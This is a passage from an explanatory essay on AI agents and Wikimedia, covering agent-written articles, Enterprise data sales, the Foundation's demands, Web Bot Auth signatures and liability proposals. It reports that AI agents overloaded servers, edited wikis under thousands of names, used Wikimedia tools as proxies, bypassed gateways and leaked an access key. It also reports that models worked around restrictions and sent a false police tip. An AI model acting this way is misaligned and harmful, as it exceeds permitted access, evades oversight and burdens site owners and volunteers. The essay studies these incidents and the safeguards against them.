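The main argument for admitting agents is that readers benefit from accurate edits whoever makes them. Wikipedia has also long accepted text from machines. Soon after it began allowing bots, a program called rambot turned US census data into short articles on most of the country's towns. In *Why every Wikimedian should be a toolmaker*, Kranen points out that some language editions consist almost entirely of machine-generated articles, and asks where to draw the line for AI.

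Rambot's articles were much easier to check, however. They all followed one pattern, so a volunteer who found an error in the pattern knew that every article had it and could correct them all the same way. A language model writes each article from scratch, so an error in one reveals little about the next, and volunteers have to compare each sentence with its source.

This makes speed a problem even if the agent is good. Suppose an agent finishes an article every 20 minutes, day and night, and a careful check takes half an hour. The agent would produce 72 articles a day, which would take 36 hours to check. Twelve volunteers would each have to spend three hours a day to keep up with one agent. Even if 70 of the 72 articles were sound, the volunteers would have to read all of them to find the other two.

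A second argument for admitting agents is that the present rules reward concealment, since an agent that reveals itself risks an immediate block but may go on editing if it stays quiet. If disclosed agents could edit under supervision, some operators who now hide their agents might disclose them. Operators like Jacobs, who want to fill gaps in the encyclopedia, seem most likely to do so. Someone who uses an agent to advertise a company would gain little from disclosing it and would probably keep it hidden.

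Some editors would object to agents even if better models eliminated their errors. The editor Barkeep49 told Adair that it matters to Wikipedians that people write their content, and hoped that readers would come to see the advantages of that. The Foundation has a similar preference, and has decided to use AI to support editors and readers instead of to generate content (Bjork-James, 2026, *The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence*).

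The two sides disagree less about agents that do narrow jobs. The bot policy already gives their operators a way to disclose them, and an agent that lists suspect citations for people to review would save volunteers time without writing any article text. The case for excluding agents that write articles is stronger as long as people have to check their work. It would weaken if volunteers came to trust other programs to compare each claim with its source, because that would remove most of the 36 hours of daily work in the example.

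## What Wikimedia asks of AI companies

The Foundation mostly has to ask AI companies to credit Wikipedia, pay for heavy use and supervise their agents. Wikimedia's volunteers can block an agent's account and the Foundation can slow its requests, but neither can force a company to do these things. The Foundation was asking for credit and payment long before October 2026. In its statement of 5 October, it also demanded that AI companies take responsibility for monitoring their agents and preventing harm, and that website owners be able to recognize agents and choose how they interact with a site.

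### Credit for Wikipedia's text

Volunteers publish Wikipedia's text under a Creative Commons license that lets anyone republish it, even for profit, if they credit the source and release any adapted version under the same license. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, said in a December 2025 interview that language models were "pretty bad at attribution", as Kolbe, Bri and HaeB (2025) report in *The "bigg" bosses*, an article in *The Signpost*. Bernadette Meehan, who was about to become the Foundation's chief executive, made the same complaint to Reuters. Wikimedia also benefits from being credited, since readers who don't learn that an answer came from Wikipedia are unlikely to visit the site, edit it or donate.

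The Foundation has little power to enforce this condition. Kolbe and colleagues point out that individual editors own the copyright in what they write, so the Foundation would generally have no standing to sue over it. The license also binds a company only if the company needs permission to copy, and US law allows some copying without permission under a doctrine called fair use.

On 29 October 2026 the Foundation tried to limit the reach of that doctrine. It asked a federal judge in New York for permission to file a brief in the combined copyright cases against OpenAI, which include one brought by The New York Times. According to Rijo (2026), in *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use*, the Foundation supports neither side and argues that training a language model on copied text is likely fair use but that retrieval likely is not. In retrieval, a chatbot searches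 the web, copies passages into its prompt next to the user's question, and builds an answer from them. If the court agreed, OpenAI would need permission to do this, which it could get for Wikipedia's text by following the license.

The Foundation also argues that copying a page from a website should not count as a "use" under copyright law. The publishers want the court to hold OpenAI liable for exactly that copying. The Foundation's position is consistent with its long-standing encouragement of copying, but by taking it, the Foundation gives up copyright as a way to act against scrapers. If it ever sued over the strain on its servers, it would have to rely on something else, such as its terms of use.

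The brief does not seem to be a response to the October findings, because the court had set rules for such submissions on 7 August and the cases concern copying rather than what agents do on a site. By 2 November, Judge Sidney Stein had not decided whether to accept it.

### What Wikimedia Enterprise sells

The Foundation wants companies that make heavy commercial use of Wikimedia content to pay for Wikimedia Enterprise, a data service that it started in 2021 and sells through a for-profit subsidiary. Customers pay for faster and more convenient delivery, since everybody already has the right to use the articles. Wikimedia Enterprise (2026) lists three main options. One API returns the latest version of an article on request, another supplies each language edition as a file with hourly updates, and a third streams changes as they happen.

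The stream sends a company only the changes, which can save a lot of traffic. Without it, checking seven million articles for changes once a day would take about 81 requests a second, mostly for pages that had stayed the same.

The service also saves customers' engineers some work. In an essay on why it built the service, Wikimedia Enterprise wrote that large companies were each rebuilding Wikimedia's projects internally for very similar purposes, such as information boxes in search results, voice assistants and digital maps. Wikimedia Enterprise says the service supplies articles in a structured form that software can read directly, along with signals of their quality. Wales said the service could also filter out recent vandalism.

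On 15 January 2026, Wikipedia's 25th birthday, the Foundation publicly named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as customers for the first time. They joined a list that included Google, the search engine Ecosia and several smaller firms. Not all five were new customers, since a report by the German news agency dpa in Malay Mail (2026) quotes the Foundation as calling Amazon and Meta existing partners. The report also describes the deals as worth millions of dollars, but its basis for this is unclear because the Foundation gave no financial details, according to the Associated Press.

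The Foundation was pursuing such deals years before November 2025, when Wales publicly urged AI companies to stop scraping and start paying, although *Mining the commons* dates the effort to the period after his appeal. Google was one of the first Enterprise customers in 2022, and by December 2025 Enterprise had reported its first full year of profit and earned back the initial investment. The scraping problem later made the Foundation's sales pitch more urgent.

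### Whether OpenAI pays

In November 2025 the Foundation asked eight companies to use Enterprise instead of scraping, according to AlternativeTo's *Wikimedia urges AI firms to stop scraping its content* (2025). Google, Meta, Microsoft and Perplexity were on the January list, but OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI were not. dpa remarked on OpenAI's absence, and the Foundation does not appear to have announced it as a customer since.

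Those four companies may be paying customers even though they aren't on the list, as Amazon and Meta were before the Foundation named them. But if OpenAI had a contract, it had an obvious reason to say so in October, when the Foundation was accusing OpenAI's agents of straining the servers.

Even if OpenAI had an Enterprise contract, its agents could have behaved much as the Foundation described. None of Enterprise's three main APIs answers the kind of structured queries that the agents sent to the Wikidata Query Service. Someone would also have had to give the agents access to Enterprise and tell them to use it. An agent that chooses its own way to look up a fact will probably use the first public page or API it finds. Enterprise suits a company that plans to copy Wikipedia, but it helps little if the company does not know what its agents are reading.

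### Volunteers' objections to Enterprise

Some volunteers think the Foundation should not sell privileged access to work it does not own. They also object that AI companies train models on text whose license requires sharing on the same terms, and then keep the models to themselves.

The Foundation responds to the complaint about privileged access by saying that it charges for a service and that the data stays open to everyone. Wales said in the December interview that researchers, nonprofits and open-source projects had "very generous limits" on free use. This answer is fair as long as free access remains practical. It became less convincing in the spring of 2026, when the new API limits disrupted volunteers' tools, although the Foundation offered volunteers free access to Enterprise on request.

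The Foundation and these critics disagree about whether AI companies must share their models. If training is fair use, as the Foundation argued in its October brief, an AI company does not need the license to train a model and so does not have to share it.

HaeB, who co-wrote the *Signpost* article, questioned whether AI companies cost Wikimedia as much as people assume. Wales had said that donors did not give money to "subsidize OpenAI costing us a ton of money". In the discussion below the article, a reader asked what share of the budget this was. HaeB had seen no attempt to calculate it and would not be surprised if it were very small. Programs already made up about 27% of pageviews in December 2020, before the AI boom, compared with 35% in the spring of 2025. HaeB added that even a considerate crawler would generate far more than its share of expensive traffic.

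These points weaken the impression of a sudden crisis. They matter less to the case for payment, because a company that sends millions of requests imposes a cost even if programs imposed similar costs in 2020. But they don't settle how large a fair payment would be. Novaknown argued in October that Wikipedia's donors were paying for the agents' traffic, and the Foundation does not appear to have published the cost of that traffic either.

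It can also be hard to know whom to charge. In a 2025 presentation, the Foundation engineer Giuseppe Lavagetto reported that most traffic labeled as coming from the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta actually came from many unrelated cloud providers. OpenAI maintains that GPTBot, its crawler for training data, respects robots.txt, the file in which site owners list pages that crawlers should not visit. If the Foundation billed companies according to the crawler labels, it would charge OpenAI for a lot of traffic that came from others.

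The Foundation can put pressure on companies that won't pay by limiting or refusing their traffic when it can recognize them. Wales said in December 2025 that it might consider blocking AI crawlers with its own tools or with those of Cloudflare, a company that shields websites from unwanted traffic. Asked about legal action, he said that he didn't know, and that he put more faith in "soft power to just shame them". He told the Associated Press that he was glad AI models learned from Wikipedia, but that their makers should "chip in and pay for your fair share" of the costs.

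### The demands of October 2026

In the October statement, as quoted in Bot Mutiny, Deckelmann wrote that OpenAI had admitted its agents could behave "unpredictably" and that the company must also "acknowledge their responsibility to monitor and prevent these risks". She complained that AI companies were leaving others to deal with the harm, including organizations smaller than Wikimedia. For example, Fortune reported in September that agents had made close to 30 edits to a high school teacher's chemistry wiki between May and July. A teacher has no security staff to trace such edits to a company.

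Deckelmann did not say how companies should monitor their agents. A company could use software to monitor its agents' requests and stop any agent that tries to edit a site or probe it for weaknesses. During tests, it could also keep agents off the live web and give them copies of sites to use instead. This would be fairly easy with Wikimedia's sites because anyone can download the text of Wikipedia and the facts in Wikidata. An agent that practiced looking up facts in a private copy would put no load on the public service and could not edit the real wikis.

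Wikimedia wants AI systems to at least "operate in a way that non-profit website owners like us can easily identify", and it wants owners to be able to choose how those systems interact with their services. For example, the Foundation might let an agent read articles, allow it a few hundred queries an hour and block it from Etherpad. Volunteers on each wiki would still decide whether the agent could edit.

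Some of this is within Wikimedia's power, but much of it needs the companies' cooperation.

| Request | What Wikimedia can do alone | What depends on others |
|---|---|---|
| Credit for content | Criticize poor attribution publicly | Companies show the source, or a court requires it |
| Payment for heavy use | Limit heavy users that it recognizes | Companies sign contracts |
| Monitoring of agents | Block accounts and limit requests after noticing a problem | Companies watch their agents and stop them |
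| Identifiable agents | Give unidentified programs lower limits | Companies attach an identity that others can check |
| Choice over agents' access | Set rules for agents that it recognizes | Companies prevent agents from disguising themselves |

The lower limits for unidentified programs give honest operators a reason to identify themselves, but they have little effect on an agent that the server classifies as a human reader.

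### Putting identification out of the agent's reach

The agents on DseWiki posted under more than 3,700 names, according to SiliconANGLE, so anyone who counted visitors by name would have thought there were thousands. The names that referred to OpenAI helped researchers trace the agents, but only because the agents happened to choose them.

A User-Agent label has the same weakness if the agent writes its own requests, because the agent can omit or change the label. It may do this without intending to deceive anyone. People on programming forums often suggest copying an ordinary browser's label when a site refuses a program's request, and an agent that has learned from those forums may try the same thing.

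A company can avoid this problem by sending all its agents' traffic through a gateway, a server between the agents and the internet. The gateway adds the identification after a request has left the agent, so the agent cannot remove it. The simplest version uses fixed network addresses that belong to the company alone. The Foundation already checks crawlers against address lists that their operators publish, and could check agents the same way. But a company that runs agents on an ordinary cloud service may share addresses with other customers, and has to update its list whenever the agents move.

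### How Web Bot Auth works

Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard, replaces the list of addresses with a cryptographic signature. It builds on HTTP Message Signatures, a 2024 standard for signing web requests. With a gateway, Web Bot Auth would work as follows.

1. The operator creates a pair of keys, which are long numbers with a mathematical link between them. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a file on its own website.
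2. When an agent requests a page, the gateway prepares a short text with the name of the site, the time, an expiry time and a reference to the key.
3. The gateway uses the private key to calculate a signature for this text. It adds the signature to the request, along with the location of the operator's key file.
4. The site that receives the request fetches the public key, or uses a copy it saved earlier. It checks that the signature fits the text, names the right site and has not expired.
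5. The site then applies whatever rules its owner has set for that operator.

Only someone with the private key can produce a valid signature, but anyone with the public key can check one. A site that receives a signed request can't reuse it to impersonate the operator on another site, because the signature contains the intended site's name. The expiry time limits how long a copied signature works.

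The signature usually covers the name of the site but not the full content of the request. It shows who sent the request, but a harmful edit can still carry a valid signature. It proves only that the sender controls a particular web domain. Anyone can buy a new domain for a few dollars, so the site's owner still has to decide which operators to trust.

Some companies have begun to use such signatures. Since 2025, OpenAI has signed requests from ChatGPT agent, which browses the web for customers. Shopify, which hosts online shops, built the standard into the limits it set on automated visitors in May 2026. Shops have a commercial reason to tell programs apart, because a shopping agent is more likely than an anonymous scraper to bring in a sale.

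The Foundation does not appear to have announced that it accepts Web Bot Auth. Its outer servers already verify the signatures on login tokens, so it would have something to build on. It would need to be careful about making signatures compulsory, because a volunteer with a small script would have to look after a key and publish a file on a website, on top of the login requirements that volunteers already found burdensome in March. It would be kinder to volunteers to offer signatures as an extra option for companies that run many agents.

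### What signatures would have changed

If OpenAI's agents had signed all their requests, the Foundation could have identified those requests within a day by searching its logs for OpenAI's key. It could have stated that OpenAI operated the agents instead of writing that it "believes" this. During the May outage, engineers could have grouped the query service's traffic by key, even if the agents used many addresses. They could then have seen whether OpenAI was among the clients overloading the database and, if so, limited all its agents together.

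Signatures would have been less useful against the attempts to use Wikimedia's tools as proxies. If an agent had gotten the citation tool to fetch a page from another site, the Foundation would have seen OpenAI's signature on the agent's request, but the other site would have received only an ordinary request from Wikimedia. If many sites began refusing signed agents, an agent trying to finish its task would have more reason to look for a proxy.

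An agent could also bypass the gateway by finding another way onto the internet, as one of OpenAI's did in July, and the gateway cannot sign those requests. So although a valid signature is good evidence of who sent a request, an unsigned request could still come from an AI company's agent.

If the company keeps its private signing key on the gateway, agents never see it and can't leak it in a web request. Fortune reported that agents had requested one page on Vanderbilt University's website tens of thousands of times, writing their queries for FBI crime data and one user's access key into a log that anyone could see. An access key identifies a person to a data service, so anyone who copied this one could have posed as its owner.

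Identifying every client would not by itself reduce the load. A known client that kept to 500 queries an hour could still have about eight running at any moment if each took a minute. To prevent this, the Foundation would have to limit the total running time of each operator's queries as well as their number.

Malicious requests are a harder problem because a site usually learns that an agent is misbehaving only when the agent acts. But OpenAI has the agent's instructions, the steps it has already taken and often its written reasoning, so it could stop the agent before it reaches Wikipedia. This is a good reason to keep demanding monitoring even if companies agree to identify their agents.

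### How OpenAI and Anthropic responded to their agents' misbehavior

OpenAI had conceded part of the Foundation's case a month before the Foundation's statement. When it acknowledged the DseWiki episode on 5 September, it said that such incidents required more transparency, according to Reuters. It had also notified more than 100 organizations and paused training before the statement came out.

The notices have reached governments as well as companies. In one, OpenAI told the New South Wales government that OpenAI's agents had accessed a state website. Bot Mutiny reports that this was the sixth Australian government site for which OpenAI had sent such a notice. A notice helps an organization investigate, but it arrives after the activity has occurred. The activity at Wikimedia may go back to May, and the Foundation was still analyzing it with OpenAI in October.

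OpenAI's review of its records, which costs more than $15 million a month, has the same limitation. Signed requests would not replace such a review, but they would let website owners search their own logs without waiting for OpenAI to finish.

The pause in training does more for prevention because it reduces the number of new agents being trained. But it doesn't help site owners recognize agents already in use, and OpenAI intended it to be temporary.

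Greig's article on the findings also mentioned Sam Altman's argument that AI's benefits make some harm acceptable. The Foundation could agree that the benefits outweigh the harm and still object, because its complaint is about who bears the harm. OpenAI earns money from better agents, while volunteers check the edits and donors pay for the servers. Wikimedia would find Altman's argument easier to accept if the companies that profit from agents also paid for the damage.

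Anthropic has had this problem too. On 9 October 2026 it reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one incident in July, a model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

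Cutting off internet access is the most direct protection either company has adopted for other people's websites, since an agent that cannot reach Wikipedia cannot edit or overload it. Anthropic has done this only for its internal evaluations, so customers' agents can still visit those sites. Anthropic published its report four days after the Foundation's statement, but the report concerned its own models' conduct, and the timing does not show that it was responding to the Foundation.

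OpenAI does not appear to have publicly promised Wikimedia anything beyond help with the investigation. It has made no known commitment to sign its agents' requests, keep them from editing without approval, or pay for the traffic.

### Proposals to make AI companies liable

At a US Senate hearing in the week before the Foundation's statement, several senators from both parties suggested that AI companies should be liable for damage their agents cause, according to Greig. The Foundation has some means to press for such rules, since it was already spending more on lobbying by July 2026, according to The New York Times' *Wikipedia Is Battling for the Soul of the Internet* (2026). In the passages of the October statement that Bot Mutiny and Greig quote, Deckelmann called on companies to accept responsibility but did not ask for damages.

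Unlike requests, liability for damage would give AI companies a financial reason to monitor their agents, even those that no outsider would ever recognize as theirs. The threat of a lawsuit could also protect the owners of small websites, who have nothing an AI company needs and little chance of shaming it.

How much it would help depends on what a website's owner has to prove. In an ordinary negligence case, the Foundation would have to show that OpenAI had been careless and that its agents had caused a loss. Causation would be difficult to prove for the May outage, because the agents' part in it remains unconfirmed. If companies were liable regardless of fault, the Foundation would no longer have to prove carelessness, but it would still have to prove that the agents caused the loss.

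Wikimedia's losses are also hard to count. The Foundation could add up the hours its engineers spent on the outage and the investigation, but the volunteers who check edits are unpaid, and the researchers whose queries failed lost their own time. If a court counted only the Foundation's expenses, the award might be too small to justify the lawsuit or to matter to a company of OpenAI's size. Congress could deal with this by setting a fixed penalty for each incident.

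It is also unclear whether the developer or the customer should pay when a customer runs the agent. The customer chooses the task, but the developer trains the model and may be the only one able to correct a general tendency to work around restrictions. The answer would be simpler in Wikimedia's case if the Foundation is right that OpenAI ran the agents itself.

Courts may address some of these questions before Congress does. Bot Mutiny has reported on a nonprofit's lawsuit claiming that the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents violated California's hacking law. Such a law would fit the activity at Wikimedia less well, because most of it consisted of requests to public pages and APIs, which anyone may use within the rules.

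Any new law would also have to deal with the fact that the company being sued holds most of the evidence. Congress could require AI companies to keep records of the requests their agents send to outside websites, and to show a site's owner the relevant records after an incident. This requirement might help Wikimedia more than damages would, because the records could help settle what caused the May outage.
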